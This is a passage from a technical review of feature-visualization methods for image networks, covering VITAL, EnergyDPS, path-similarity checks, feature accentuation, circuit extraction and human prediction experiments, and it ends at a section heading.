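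Another experiment shows how much the references matter. When Görgün and colleagues added 5, 10 and then 20 photographs from outside the class to the reference set, CLIP's score fell from 66.6% to 61.0%, 56.2% and 47.3%. The network had not changed, so the whole change in the pictures came from the references. Yet the target network's score, the only measure related to faithfulness, stayed above 99.8% throughout.

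For 90 inner units, they compared how strongly each method's pictures and the unit's 50 strongest photographs activated the unit. A VITAL picture activated the unit more than a strong photograph did about 56% of the time, and a MACO picture did so about 26% of the time. This is again a weak test of faithfulness, because it shows only that the picture activates the unit. Visualizations usually activate a unit far more than photographs do, so the low figure for MACO is odd, and the comparison may understate what a well-tuned older method can achieve.

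In VITAL's first user study, 58 people rated how well class pictures fitted the class name, rated how well pictures of inner units matched the patches that most activated those units, and described some pictures in their own words without knowing the class. VITAL did best on all three tasks, but the tasks mostly measure plausibility. Those with class pictures assume that the network represents a hamburger as people do. The comparison with patches is closer to a test of faithfulness, but VITAL makes its pictures by imitating such patches, which partly explains a good match.

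The other study comes closest to measuring faithfulness, because its 42 participants used the pictures to judge how changes to a photograph, such as covering part of it, would affect a unit. For inner units, they were right 95.2% of the time with VITAL, 88.9% with MACO and 87.3% with the Fourier method. For class units, they were right 100% of the time with both VITAL and DeepInversion, and 92.9% with MACO. This is the best evidence for VITAL, although it covers only nine inner units and four classes.

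### A distribution instead of a single picture

A penalty, a generator and a set of references all trade naturalness against activation, but none of them defines the right balance. Guancheng Zhou and colleagues define it exactly in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*. They look for a distribution of images, from which a researcher can draw several examples.

Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of image *x* among natural images, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the method shows it. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far *q* is from *p*:

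KL(*q*‖*p*) = Σ *q*(*x*) log(*q*(*x*)/*p*(*x*))

It is zero if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if *q* includes an image that *p* rules out. Zhou and colleagues ask for the *q* with the smallest divergence whose mean activation is at least some target *m*. They call this the KL-minimal soft-constraint principle. The constraint is soft because only the average has to reach the target, so single images may fall below it. If *m* is above the natural average and within reach, the solution is

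*q*(*x*) = *p*(*x*)·exp(β*s*(*x*))/*Z*

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1 and β is the number that brings the mean activation to exactly *m*. At β = 0 the formula returns natural images, and the mean activation rises as β grows.

The proof is short. Take any other distribution *r* that meets the target. Since log(*q*/*p*) = β*s* − log *Z*, the definition of the divergence gives

KL(*r*‖*p*) = KL(*r*‖*q*) + β·(mean activation under *r*) − log *Z*

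The mean activation under *r* is at least *m*, and β*m* − log *Z* equals KL(*q*‖*p*), so KL(*r*‖*p*) is at least KL(*r*‖*q*) + KL(*q*‖*p*). KL(*r*‖*q*) is positive whenever *r* differs from *q*, so every other distribution that meets the target is farther from natural images than *q* is.

Suppose a unit responds to spots, and natural images come in three types: plain (90%, activation 0), faintly spotted (9%, activation 1) and heavily spotted (1%, activation 3). At β = 1, the formula multiplies these shares by 1, 2.72 and 20.09 and rescales them to sum to 100%. A researcher could instead use a hard constraint, keeping only the images whose activation is above a cutoff.

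| Distribution | Plain | Faintly spotted | Heavily spotted | Mean activation | KL from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural images | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Soft, β = 1 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Soft, β = 1.39 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 1.20 | 1.02 |
| Cutoff at 0.5 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.20 | 2.30 |
| Cutoff at 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.61 |

The soft distribution with β = 1.39 has the same mean activation as the cutoff at 0.5 but is less than half as far from natural images. Zhou and colleagues prove that a cutoff can never be closer to natural images than the soft distribution with the same mean activation.

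They find two other faults in cutoffs. First, strong activations are usually rare, so most images above a cutoff are only just above it. With the cutoff at 0.5, nine images in ten are faintly spotted, and a viewer would get a poor idea of what excites the unit most. Second, a small change in the cutoff can change the sample abruptly. As the cutoff rises past 1, faintly spotted images go from 90% of the sample to none, and the divergence from the old distribution to the new one is infinite. Under the soft principle, a small change in β changes each kind of image's share only slightly. These criticisms apply to random draws from above a cutoff. Researchers who display only the few strongest photographs have a different problem, because they see only extremes. Soft weighting can have the same problem, since on a finite dataset a large enough β puts nearly all the weight on the top photographs.

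Zhou and colleagues tested the theory on points in a plane instead of images, so that they could compute everything. The "natural" points formed four clusters around the center, and the activation depended only on a point's direction from the center. They compared soft weighting with a cutoff at mean activations of 5, 6 and 7. To reach a mean of 5, the cutoff moved 20.3% of the probability away from the natural distribution, and soft weighting moved 15.0%. For a mean of 7, they moved 62.0% and 51.0%. The share of points within 0.05 above the cutoff was nearly the same for both methods at a mean of 5 (1.03% and 1.01%) but differed at 7 (1.86% and 0.83%). Raising the target from 7 to 7.08 moved 3.5% of the probability under the cutoff and 1.9% under soft weighting. Soft weighting's advantages are therefore real but modest in this setting, and even the closest distribution can be far from natural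 if the target is high.

The principle also makes a unit's preference harder to see. In the spots example with β = 1, two thirds of the images are plain and don't activate the unit at all. They appear because plain images are common. A viewer shown ten images from this set would have to compare them with ten ordinary images to notice that spots had become more frequent.

The formula also leaves whatever appears alongside the spots in its natural proportions at each level of activation, because it multiplies all images with the same activation by the same factor. If 80% of the photographs that activate a dog unit to a given degree contain grass, then 80% of the samples at that activation will too, even if grass has no effect on the unit. The most natural distribution therefore can't separate causes from correlates, an ability that Olah and his co-authors saw as the strength of activation maximization.

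### What a diffusion model puts into the picture

Nobody can write down *p* for real photographs, so Zhou and colleagues replace it with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps. At every step, their method, EnergyDPS, estimates what the finished image will look like, computes the feature's activation on that estimate, and shifts the image in the direction that increases the activation. This shift is an approximation, because an exact version would need a different correction at each noise level, which nobody knows how to compute in general.

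They tested EnergyDPS on DINOv3, an image network that learned from photographs without labels, using features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder. They compared it with a version of MACO and with DiffExplainer, which searches for a text prompt that makes a commercial-style image generator produce pictures that activate the feature. For each of 100 random features, they tuned every method so that its pictures activated the feature about as strongly as the four photographs that activated it most. On QualiCLIP, an automatic image-quality score, EnergyDPS got 0.58, MACO 0.42 and DiffExplainer 0.33. On NRQM, another such score, EnergyDPS and DiffExplainer both got about 6.8, and MACO got 4.5.

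Without knowing the method, four people and two AI models also rated from 1 to 4 how clearly each set of four pictures showed a shared concept. The summary figures for people appear to leave out one of the four raters. Averaging all four gives 2.9 for EnergyDPS, 2.0 for MACO and 1.8 for DiffExplainer. The raters disagreed a lot about the gap between EnergyDPS and MACO. One gave them 2.90 and 2.77, while another gave them 3.57 and 1.02. The comparison may also be unfair to MACO, because the version that Zhou and colleagues describe optimizes pixels directly, which the original does not.

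Checking that images activate a feature equally is a minimal test of faithfulness, and all the other measures here test plausibility. The check catches some failures. For a feature that looked wing-like, a method restricted to ordinary words in its prompts reached an activation of only 1.4, while the others reached about 15, because the restriction was too strong a prior for the optimizer to show the feature at all.

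But pictures that activate a feature equally can have very different content. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues pulled the pictures towards a text description of a great white shark while keeping the feature's activation between 16.1 and 17.7. As the pull grew stronger, the pictures changed into something quite different. They present this as a warning against mixing other goals into a visualization. It is also a reason to worry about the generator, which may influence which of the many equally activating pictures the method produces.

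The generator's errors can therefore affect the pictures. EnergyDPS aims to sample images in proportion to *p*θ(*x*)·exp(β*s*(*x*)), where *p*θ is the generator's distribution, not the natural one. Suppose the generator draws heavily spotted images only 0.1% of the time instead of 1%. At β = 1, their share of the samples drops from 15% to 1.7%, so the viewer may never see the images that activate the unit most. If the generator never draws them, they won't appear at any value of β.

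Errors in the other direction can be worse. Suppose one generated image in 10,000 contains a glitch that happens to activate the unit at 10, far above anything in nature. At β = 1, the formula multiplies that image's weight by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000, and after normalization the glitch would appear in about 62% of the samples. A flaw that nobody would notice in ordinary use could then dominate the explanation.

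### Controls for the prior

The most direct control is to run the same generator on random directions. A direction is a weighted sum of the units in a layer, and if the weights are random, there is little reason to expect it to stand for anything. The researcher would use the same sampler and settings for random directions and learned features, and aim for pictures that activate both equally strongly relative to how strongly photographs activate them. If raters found a clear shared concept in the pictures for random directions as often as in those for learned features, the clarity would come from the generator. A network with random weights could serve as another baseline. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Görgün and colleagues report running either control.

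Zhou and colleagues did run some partial controls. They used EnergyDPS on 100 random neurons as well as 100 autoencoder features, and had GPT-5.4 rate the pictures. The features averaged 2.90 out of 4 and the neurons 2.24, with 74% of features and 28% of neurons passing a threshold of 2.5. This shows that the generator doesn't make everything look coherent. But the neurons belong to a trained network and may well detect something, so the 28% can't be used as a false-positive rate.

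They also checked whether guiding the generator toward a feature changes the pictures. For one feature, they compared 2,000 unguided samples with 2,000 guided ones at each of three strengths, using a standard measure of distance between sets of images. Two unguided sets were 0.32 apart, while the guided sets were 29.7, 49.5 and 64.7 from the unguided samples as activation increased. EnergyDPS is therefore not just reproducing its prior, although a glitch that activated the feature would also increase the distance.

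The most revealing control replaced the generator with one trained only on photographs of faces. The average QualiCLIP score fell from 0.58 to 0.48, and NRQM stayed at about 6.7. Zhou and colleagues take the drop as evidence that a narrow prior distorts the result, and say that explanations should be understood relative to the chosen prior. But the faces-only version still beat their MACO baseline on both scores, across 100 features chosen at random. A faces-only generator is unlikely to depict such features accurately, so these scores must largely reflect how polished its images look.

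Swapping generators would be more informative if researchers compared what the pictures show. If a wing-like feature produced feathers with one generator and hair with another, the fine parallel strands common to both would be a better guess at what the feature detects than feathers or hair. Researchers can make a similar comparison with one generator by starting from the same noise with and without guidance and looking at what changes.

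A harder test would use a unit whose preference researchers already know and photographs rarely satisfy, such as a hand-built checkerboard detector. A strong natural-image prior should do badly on it, and the size of the failure would show how much the prior can hide. Zhou and colleagues concede that their prior may miss evidence that matters to the model but does not look natural. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are at particular risk of being missed, because a generator can produce convincing photographs without reproducing them.

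## Does the network process the picture as it processes photographs?

A strong activation doesn't show how the network produced it. Bladon and Bent write that their network need not be treating the synthetic face as a face "in any everyday sense", although it responded much more strongly to that face than to a photograph. The signal may have passed through quite different units than it would for a photograph.

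Geirhos and colleagues built a network that processes visualizations differently from photographs. They added a unit to Inception-V1, the classifier that Olah and his co-authors had visualized. The unit copies the network's existing output for "feather" when the network receives a photograph, and its output for "donut" when it receives a visualization. A small extra network switches between the two, and it distinguished photographs from visualizations with 99.5% accuracy on images it had not seen in training. The new unit therefore detects feathers in photographs, but activation maximization produces a picture of a donut.

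An ordinary network contains no such switch. But if a small network can learn to tell visualizations from photographs so easily, the two must differ in simple, consistent ways, and an ordinary network could respond to those differences without anyone intending it. Geirhos and colleagues therefore compared how an unmodified Inception-V1 processes the two kinds of image.

### Comparing activations layer by layer

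The test uses units in the last layer, where each unit stands for one class, so nobody has to guess what it should respond to. For example, the researcher makes a visualization of the "cat" unit, feeds this picture back through the network and records the activations in every layer, then does the same with photographs of cats. If the picture shows what makes the network recognize cats, it should contain typical cat features such as paws. Earlier units that respond to paws in photographs should then respond to the picture too.

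Geirhos and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation to compare a layer's activations for two images. They ranked the activations for each image from lowest to highest, then measured how well the two rankings agreed. The correlation is 1 if the order is the same, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

The raw correlation is hard to interpret. Two unrelated photographs have something in common, such as a blue sky, and two photographs of cats never agree completely. The researchers therefore put the result on a scale between two baselines:

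score = (*s*_vis − *s*_diff) / (*s*_same − *s*_diff)

Here *s*_vis is the average correlation between a class's visualizations and its photographs, *s*_same is the average between photographs of the same class, and *s*_diff is the average between photographs of different classes. Suppose that in some layer *s*_same is 0.30, *s*_diff is 0.10 and *s*_vis is 0.12. The score is then (0.12 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10) = 0.1, so the visualizations are only a tenth of the way from photographs of other classes to photographs of the right class.

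They picked ten classes at random, made ten visualizations of each with the method of Olah and his co-authors, and computed the score for 138 layers and sub-layers, the largest of which has 802,816 activations. Comparing all the available photographs of different classes would have taken about 1,800 years of computing, so they compared a sample of pairs. They left out photographs the network had misclassified and a few layers in which the two baselines almost coincided. They also smoothed the curve over seven neighboring layers.

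The score stayed close to zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network. In those layers, a visualization of an airplane had about as little in common with photographs of airplanes as a photograph of a pizza did. The score rose only in the last third. Two other measures of similarity gave the same result.

A low score in the earliest layers is to be expected, as Geirhos and colleagues accept. Those layers respond to edges and textures, and a picture can have an unnatural texture and still show the right object. A low score in the middle layers is more troubling, because Olah and his co-authors described units there as detecting parts of objects. If a picture of a cat produces activity in those layers that is unrelated to the activity real cats produce, the picture is a poor guide to how the network recognizes cats.

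The rise in correlation at the end is weaker evidence of similar processing than it looks. The optimizer was raising the class output, which depends directly on the last few layers, so it had to produce suitable activations there in some way. Geirhos and colleagues also warn that a higher correlation in late layers does not mean the activations came about in the same way.

### Different in kind, or merely unusual?

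A reviewer asked whether the visualizations failed only because they are out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the network was trained on. To test this, Geirhos and colleagues recomputed both baselines with photographs from two other collections. ImageNet-V2 has the same classes as ImageNet, the network's training set, but its photographs differ enough that standard networks lose roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of accuracy. NINCO contains only objects outside ImageNet's classes.

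The similarity between photographs of the same NINCO class stayed well above that of the visualizations, except in the last few layers. If unfamiliar photographs were enough to disrupt the network's processing, this new baseline would have been low, and the visualizations would have compared better with it. The researchers conclude that a simple shift from familiar to unfamiliar photographs can't explain the result, but they leave open the possibility that visualizations are much farther from ordinary photographs than NINCO is.

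The control has a weakness that the paper doesn't discuss. It compares NINCO photographs with each other, whereas the original check compares visualizations with ordinary photographs. If every cat in a dataset were photographed through a green filter, two of those photographs might produce very similar activations, while a green photograph and an ordinary one might produce activations with little in common. A baseline made only from green photographs would stay high and hide the filter's effect.

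A fairer control would compare images across the two collections, such as line drawings of cats with photographs of cats. If the network labeled the drawings correctly but they also scored close to zero in the middle layers, a score near zero would be normal for unusual images of cats, including ones the network recognizes. If the drawings scored 0.6 and visualizations scored zero, the case against visualizations would be much stronger.

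### What a low correlation leaves open

Geirhos and colleagues define a path as the part of the network that connects the input to one chosen unit, but they measure the activation of every unit in a layer, including units with no influence on the chosen one. Two images can therefore score as dissimilar even when the path processes them in the same way. Suppose a layer has five units and only the first affects the output for "cat". A photograph gives the activations 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and a visualization gives 4, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rank correlation is zero, yet both images produce the same "cat" output in the same way, through the first unit. Activation maximization does nothing to keep irrelevant units in a natural state, so some of the low similarity may come from those units.

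A high correlation can also mislead. Suppose all five units now have equal weight in the output. A photograph activates them at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and a visualization at 50, 4, 3, 2 and 1. The order is the same, so the rank correlation is 1. But the first unit supplies a third of the output for the photograph and five sixths for the visualization. Visualizations often activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so this case is plausible.

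The score also depends on where features appear in the image, because the program compares each channel at each position. In the VITAL example, the nose channel has four positions. One image gives 0, 0, 1 and 6, and another, with the nose on the opposite side, gives 6, 1, 0 and 0. The rank correlation for this channel is about −0.89, although the channel responds to a nose in both images. Photographers tend to put the animal in the middle, which makes photographs of a class more alike, while visualizations often repeat a pattern all over the image. Averaging each channel over its positions before correlating would show how much of the gap comes from layout. Weighting each activation by its estimated effect on the chosen output would reduce the influence of the irrelevant units, but the check would then depend on the method used to make the estimates.

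Anyone who says that a visualization shows how the network processes photographs of cats still needs to explain why the middle layers respond so differently to the visualization and the photographs. Layout and irrelevant units may not be the whole explanation. But the experiment doesn't establish that the unit ignores what the picture shows. On their conference poster, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues recommend using visualizations to come up with hypotheses rather than to confirm them. That advice fits the evidence better than their statement that visualizations "do not explain how neural networks process natural images".

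### Newer networks

The experiment tested only one visualization method on the class units of Inception-V1, a network from 2014. Researchers mostly want pictures of units inside a network, where they don't know the right answer in advance. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that other networks might give different results.

Görgün and colleagues provide some evidence on newer networks, though they looked at the last hidden layer and the output and did not run the layer-by-layer check. They made pictures of five dog breeds by several methods, then plotted the last hidden layer's activations for these pictures and for real photographs as points on a plane. The photographs formed five separate clusters. The pictures made by activation maximization in a Fourier parameterization, a method close to the one Geirhos and colleagues tested, all landed in a single spot away from every photograph. This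 kind of plot distorts distances, so it can't show how far the pictures were from the photographs, but their clustering suggests that they had more in common with one another than with the dogs they were supposed to show.

The networks often mislabeled these pictures too. Five networks, including two vision transformers, assigned between 15.5% and 60.1% of their Fourier pictures to the intended class. These rates are surprising because the pictures were made to raise that class's score. Görgün and colleagues attribute them to irrelevant features in the pictures that raise other scores. Better settings might have given higher rates, but the problem is evidently not confined to one old network, and here it also affected the layers in which Inception-V1 had looked best.

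Pictures from DeepInversion fell in the correct clusters, but Görgün and colleagues found it hard to see a dog in them. A picture can therefore produce natural activations late in the network and still be of little use to people.

### The cow and the grass

A picture can also pass the check and look clear but be wrong about what a unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues suppose that every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, and that a unit that seems to detect cows responds only to the grass. A visualization method produces a realistic cow on grass. The network processes this picture much as it processes photographs of cows, since they contain the same things, so the picture gets a high score. The viewer sees no sign that the unit doesn't respond to the cow.

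The true picture would score lower than the misleading one. An image of grass alone would match the photographs only in the units that respond to grass, while the misleading picture also matches them in the units that respond to cows. A researcher who chose between the two by score would pick the misleading one.

This matters most for methods designed to imitate photographs. VITAL would probably do well on the check, because it optimizes something close to what the check measures. Its class pictures would also show cows, whatever the class unit responded to. Passing the check is better evidence for a method that does not aim at natural activations. To expose the grass detector, a researcher would have to separate the cow from the grass that always appears with it, for example by editing the cow out of the photographs and seeing whether the activation drops.

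### Starting from a photograph

The method of *Feature Accentuation*, which exaggerates what a unit responds to in a real photograph, was a direct response to the failed check. A penalty keeps the network's internal response close to the original one. Write *x*₀ for the photograph, *x* for the altered image and *h* for the list of activations in a chosen earlier layer. The optimizer maximizes

*f*(τ(*x*)) − λ‖*h*(τ(*x*)) − *h*(τ(*x*₀))‖

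where τ is a random crop with some added noise, the same for both images, and the double bars stand for the distance between the two lists. At every step, the program averages the result over 16 random choices of τ.

The results depended heavily on which layer the penalty applied to. With a penalty on the pixels themselves, the optimizer spread faint patterns over the whole image, much as in an adversarial example. With a penalty on a late layer, objects appeared that were not in the photograph. An early layer worked best, and the optimizer mostly strengthened details that were already there. One network had labeled a photograph of a barber shop as a truck. Accentuating "truck" suggested that the network had mistaken the shop's wrinkled curtain for the side of a truck.

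The researchers then ran a version of the path check, using an ordinary correlation averaged over pairs of images and over all layers. Conventional visualizations again did badly. Accentuated photographs correlated more strongly with photographs of the class than those photographs did with one another, and the paper calls such images "supernatural".

A visualization can be more similar to photographs of a class than they are to each other, although Geirhos and colleagues had treated the similarity between two such photographs as the highest a visualization could reach. Suppose a photograph's activations are the sum of a part that the whole class shares and an independent part of its own, and that two photographs correlate at 0.25. An image that produced only the shared part would correlate with each of them at √0.25 = 0.5. Exaggerating the typical features of a class may have this effect.

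The result is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of it follows from the method. An unaltered photograph would also pass, and the penalty pulls the activations towards those of a photograph. The paper's own tests show how much the penalty matters. With λ at zero, an image that started as a photograph drifted away from natural photographs and came to resemble a conventional visualization. With a very large λ, the early layers stayed natural but similarity in later layers fell. Only values in between gave the supernatural scores.

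A more demanding test would measure only the effect of the optimizer's changes. If accentuating "knot" in a photograph of a rope shifts the activations in the same direction as tying a real knot in the rope, then the network is responding to the exaggeration as it would to a real knot. Comparing whole images can't show this, because most of each image is still the original photograph.

Accentuation can also fail in its own way, by adding features that the network did not see in the photograph. When the researchers accentuated the classes that a photograph of an iguana activated least, the optimizer changed the photograph drastically, and a viewer might have concluded that the network saw something like a school bus in the iguana. They therefore recommend showing the altered image only where an attribution map shows that the original photograph contributed to the activation. The map has to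 be scaled across many photographs, so that the map for a photograph without the feature is nearly blank. The explanation then depends on the attribution map being right.

They also tested whether accentuated photographs help people, using photographs that activated a feature strongly but differed from its top-activating examples. Participants saw such a photograph, with some explanation or none, and then chose which of two similar images would also activate the feature. They were right 50.3% of the time with no explanation (chance is 50%), 55.9% with top-activating examples and 58.4% with accentuated photographs. The paper reports a significant advantage for accentuation (*p* = 0.021), which is hard to reconcile with its standard errors of about 5 percentage points, twice the gap between the two kinds of explanation. Either way, the accentuated photographs were not very informative, even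 though they produced natural activations.

### Is there one path to compare with?

So far, the path has been loosely defined, and researchers have approximated it by comparing activations. Circuit extraction searches for the connections between a network's components. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer et al., 2026) applies it to vision transformers, in which each layer's components read a shared running total and add to it. A connection carries one component's contribution to another, and a circuit is a set of connections sufficient for a task, such as recognizing zebras.

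The Vi-CD method uses pairs of images. One is a photograph of a zebra, and the other is the same photograph after an image-editing program has removed the zebra and filled in the background. Vi-CD goes through the network's connections one at a time, replacing the signal each carries for the zebra photograph with the signal it carries for the edited one. If the "zebra" score hardly changes, Vi-CD leaves the connection out of the circuit. On one vision transformer, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections kept nearly all the accuracy.

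Żukowska and colleagues extracted 20 circuits for each class, each from a different sample of 128 photographs. To compare two circuits, they divided the number of connections in both by the number in at least one. The result was typically between 0.6 and 0.8. Two circuits of 100 connections each would share 75 at 0.6 and about 89 at 0.8. Across all classes, 34.5% of connections appeared in at least 90% of the circuits for a class. Circuits for similar classes, such as two breeds of corgi, overlapped more than circuits for a corgi and a revolver.

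Żukowska and colleagues think the circuits vary because the network is redundant, with several overlapping circuits able to do the same job. They also acknowledge that the extraction procedure is partly random, and that small differences in which connections it picks can add up. If two connections carry the same information, removing one does little harm as long as the other remains, so the procedure keeps only one, and a slightly different sample could reverse the choice. The network would then contain the duplicates, and the method would determine which one appears in the circuit. Circuits also became more consistent as the number of photographs rose from 8 to 128, so some of the variation comes from using too few photographs.

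A visualization that doesn't activate one extracted circuit may still be processed naturally, because the network may not use the same circuit for every photograph of a zebra either. Geirhos and colleagues partly accounted for this by measuring how much photographs of a class differ from one another, and a test based on circuits would need a similar baseline.

Writing the word "orange" across a photograph can make CLIP label it as an orange. In the same work, Żukowska and colleagues extracted circuits for this effect and suppressed the signal that the text added along them. With large text, the trick's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on photographs without text fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. Suppressing the signal along randomly chosen connections worked much less well. An unmodified network can evidently reach a label from written words by a route it hardly needs for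 ordinary photographs. However, the accuracy figure covers photographs of all classes, so it doesn't show whether the network still recognized real oranges as well as before.

Researchers could test visualizations in a similar way by extracting many circuits for "zebra", restricting the network to each circuit in turn, and comparing how much of the "zebra" score remains for a visualization and for new photographs of zebras. If the score stayed high for the photographs but fell sharply for the visualization, the visualization's score would depend on connections that the photographs' scores do not. Unlike the correlation, this result would not be affected by irrelevant units. One practical difficulty is that Vi-CD needs a matching image with the zebra removed, and stripes may cover the whole visualization.

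Even this test would miss the grass detector. Vi-CD removes the animal and leaves the background, so connections that carry information about grass carry the same information for both images, and Vi-CD leaves them out of the circuit. Since the network still receives that information through connections outside the circuit, a circuit for "cow" could look complete even if the output depended mostly on grass.

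## Can people use the picture to predict what the network does?

A picture may help people even if the network processes it strangely in the middle layers. If an engineer can study the pictures for a unit and then tell which new photographs will activate it, the pictures have done much of what researchers want from them.

Asking people to predict how a unit will respond to new photographs is a better test than asking them how clear its picture looks, because a prediction can be wrong. The researcher runs the photographs through the network, records the activations, and compares them with the predictions. If a unit responds to stripes in photographs but its picture shows mostly dots, a viewer who trusts the picture will choose dotted photographs and do no better than guessing.

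People can often guess well without any explanation, so a test needs a control group. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, defines the usefulness of an explanation as a difference:

utility = P(correct prediction with the explanation) − P(correct prediction without it)

Jacovi and Goldberg's example of highlighted punctuation marks shows that a high value doesn't prove the explanation is faithful. A low value is also ambiguous, since the picture may be accurate but too hard to read. The test measures how much an explanation helps particular people with particular images.

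### Choosing between two photographs

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) reports the first such test on units in the middle of an image network, using Inception-V1 and the visualization method of Olah and his co-authors. Participants saw nine reference images that activated a unit strongly on one side of the screen and nine that activated it as little as possible on the other. Between them were two new photographs, one from each end of the unit's range. Participants picked the one they thought activated the unit strongly, rated their confidence, and then saw the right answer. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

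Ten people who knew about image networks judged 45 units, 36 chosen at random across nine layers and nine hand-picked because their pictures looked easy to interpret. Participants were right 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic reference images, 92 ± 2% with photographs, and close to chance with no references (margins are two standard errors). The synthetic images helped a lot, but people made more than twice as many mistakes with them as with photographs, were less confident, and took about 3.7 seconds longer to answer correctly. Participants did better with photographs in most layers. This surprised the researchers, who had included photographs only as a simple baseline.

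A second experiment, with 10 experts and 13 lay people, covered 80 units and varied the number of reference images. When participants saw just one strongly activating image, they were right 73 ± 4% of the time with a photograph and 64 ± 5% with a synthetic picture. The 64% matters most to readers of research papers, which often show one picture per unit. With the full display from the first experiment, accuracy was 91 ± 3% for photographs, about the same as in the first experiment, and 72 ± 4% for synthetic pictures, down from 82%. The margins reflect differences between participants but not the choice of units, so the 82% is less certain than it looks.

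Experts did no better than lay people (*p* = 0.44), and hand-picked units were only slightly easier than random ones. With so few participants and only nine hand-picked units, these comparisons could have missed moderate differences. Still, they suggest that inexperience was not why people did badly with synthetic pictures.

Participants disagreed widely about how intuitive the synthetic pictures were, and a few called them exhausting to understand. Borowski and colleagues write that they were often surprised when participants found the correct photograph, and couldn't tell how the participants had done it. In those cases, a right answer is weak evidence that the picture showed what the unit detects.

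Borowski and colleagues argue that the test images should be natural images, because people want explanations in order to understand what networks do with natural images. That seems right, although one could object that testing on photographs gave photographs an unfair advantage as explanations. Even an accurate picture doesn't serve this purpose if people cannot connect it to photographs.

### Which part of the photograph matters?

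The comparison has a more serious weakness. If the nine reference photographs and the correct new photograph all show a dog on grass, participants will pick the right one without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. Olah and his co-authors expected synthetic pictures to be better at separating what causes a unit to respond from what only tends to appear with the cause.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this by covering parts of photographs. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain 90-by-90-pixel square over part of it. They put one square where it reduced the activation most and the other where the activation stayed highest. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that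 a unit detects dogs' heads should choose the copy where the head is visible.

Five groups of 50 people, recruited online, did the task. One group saw synthetic pictures as references, one saw photographs, one saw a mixture of the two, and one saw photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch. A control group saw no references. The control group was right 60 ± 3% of the time, compared with 67 ± 4% for the group that saw synthetic pictures. The other three groups scored between 66% and 67%. Only the control group differed significantly from the rest.

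The utility of the synthetic pictures was therefore about 7 percentage points, compared with roughly 30 in the first experiment of Borowski and colleagues. Even 7 points may overstate how much the pictures helped, because participants could have scored 63% without any information about the unit, either by always choosing the copy in which the main object is less hidden or by always choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area.

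Photographs no longer helped people more than synthetic pictures in this task, as one would expect if some of their earlier advantage came from things that merely appear together. But synthetic pictures did not help more than photographs either, although the task tests exactly what they are supposed to be good at. Given the margins of error, the experiment could have missed an advantage of about five points, so it rules out only a large one.

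The low scores are partly due to the task. A square of fixed size may cover only half of a dog's head, and in some trials the two copies activated the unit almost equally. Accuracy tended to be higher when the activations differed more. Carelessness among participants is a less likely explanation, because the two lead researchers also took the test and scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the participants.

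Accuracy also varied a lot between units. It was close to chance or a little above it for most units and high for a few, but for one unit people were clearly wrong more often than right. For most units, accuracy was similar whichever references people saw. Difficulty seems to have depended more on the unit and the photographs than on the kind of explanation.

### Larger networks and less extreme photographs

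These experiments used a network from 2014, and there were reasons to hope later networks would be easier to interpret. A larger network has more units, so fewer of them need to respond to several unrelated things. Networks trained on more data also tend to make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) compared nine networks on the task with two new photographs. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights, and their training sets ranged from about a million images to 400 million. For each network, at least 63 people judged 84 randomly chosen units, and about 30 people saw each unit.

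With photographs as references, people's accuracy was around 80% for every network, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (Inception-V1), the oldest. People did worse with synthetic pictures than with photographs for every network tested with both. The researchers did not test synthetic pictures for vision transformers because they found no sound, generally accepted way to make them. With synthetic pictures, people did significantly better on an adversarially trained ResNet-50 than on the ordinary version. The clearer pictures that Engstrom and colleagues obtained from such networks therefore do help people predict, but photographs helped far more.

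So far, the new photographs had come from the very ends of each unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the networks with slightly less extreme photographs. The strongly activating one now came from the 99th percentile, so one photograph in a hundred activated the unit even more. The reference images stayed the same. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic reference images. It also dropped sharply with reference photographs, and fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

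This is the most damaging result for synthetic pictures in the series. A photograph at the 99th percentile activates the unit more than nearly all others do, yet the synthetic pictures barely helped people recognize it. The result also fits the human test in *Feature Accentuation*, where top-activating examples gave people little help with photographs unlike those examples.

The harder test would be unfair if a unit behaved one way at its most extreme activations and another way just below them. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found a single smooth one, so they infer that the same behavior covers both ranges. That inference is weak, because a unit that responds most strongly to cat faces and a little less to cars could easily have a smooth distribution too. But such a unit would respond to cars in ordinary use, so a viewer who had seen only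 cat faces would have an incomplete understanding of it.

Units that were easy with extreme photographs did not reliably stay easy in the harder versions, so a researcher can't use the easy test to find units whose pictures are safe to rely on in general.

People also do worse with language models when the examples do not all come from a feature's strongest activations. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025), people saw texts that activated a sparse-autoencoder feature, along with one that did not belong, and tried to pick it out. They were right 65% of the time on average across 56 features, and 78% of the time when the texts came from the most strongly activating ranges. They were given no explanation of the feature, so the test measured how much the texts had in common.

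### Scoring units without people

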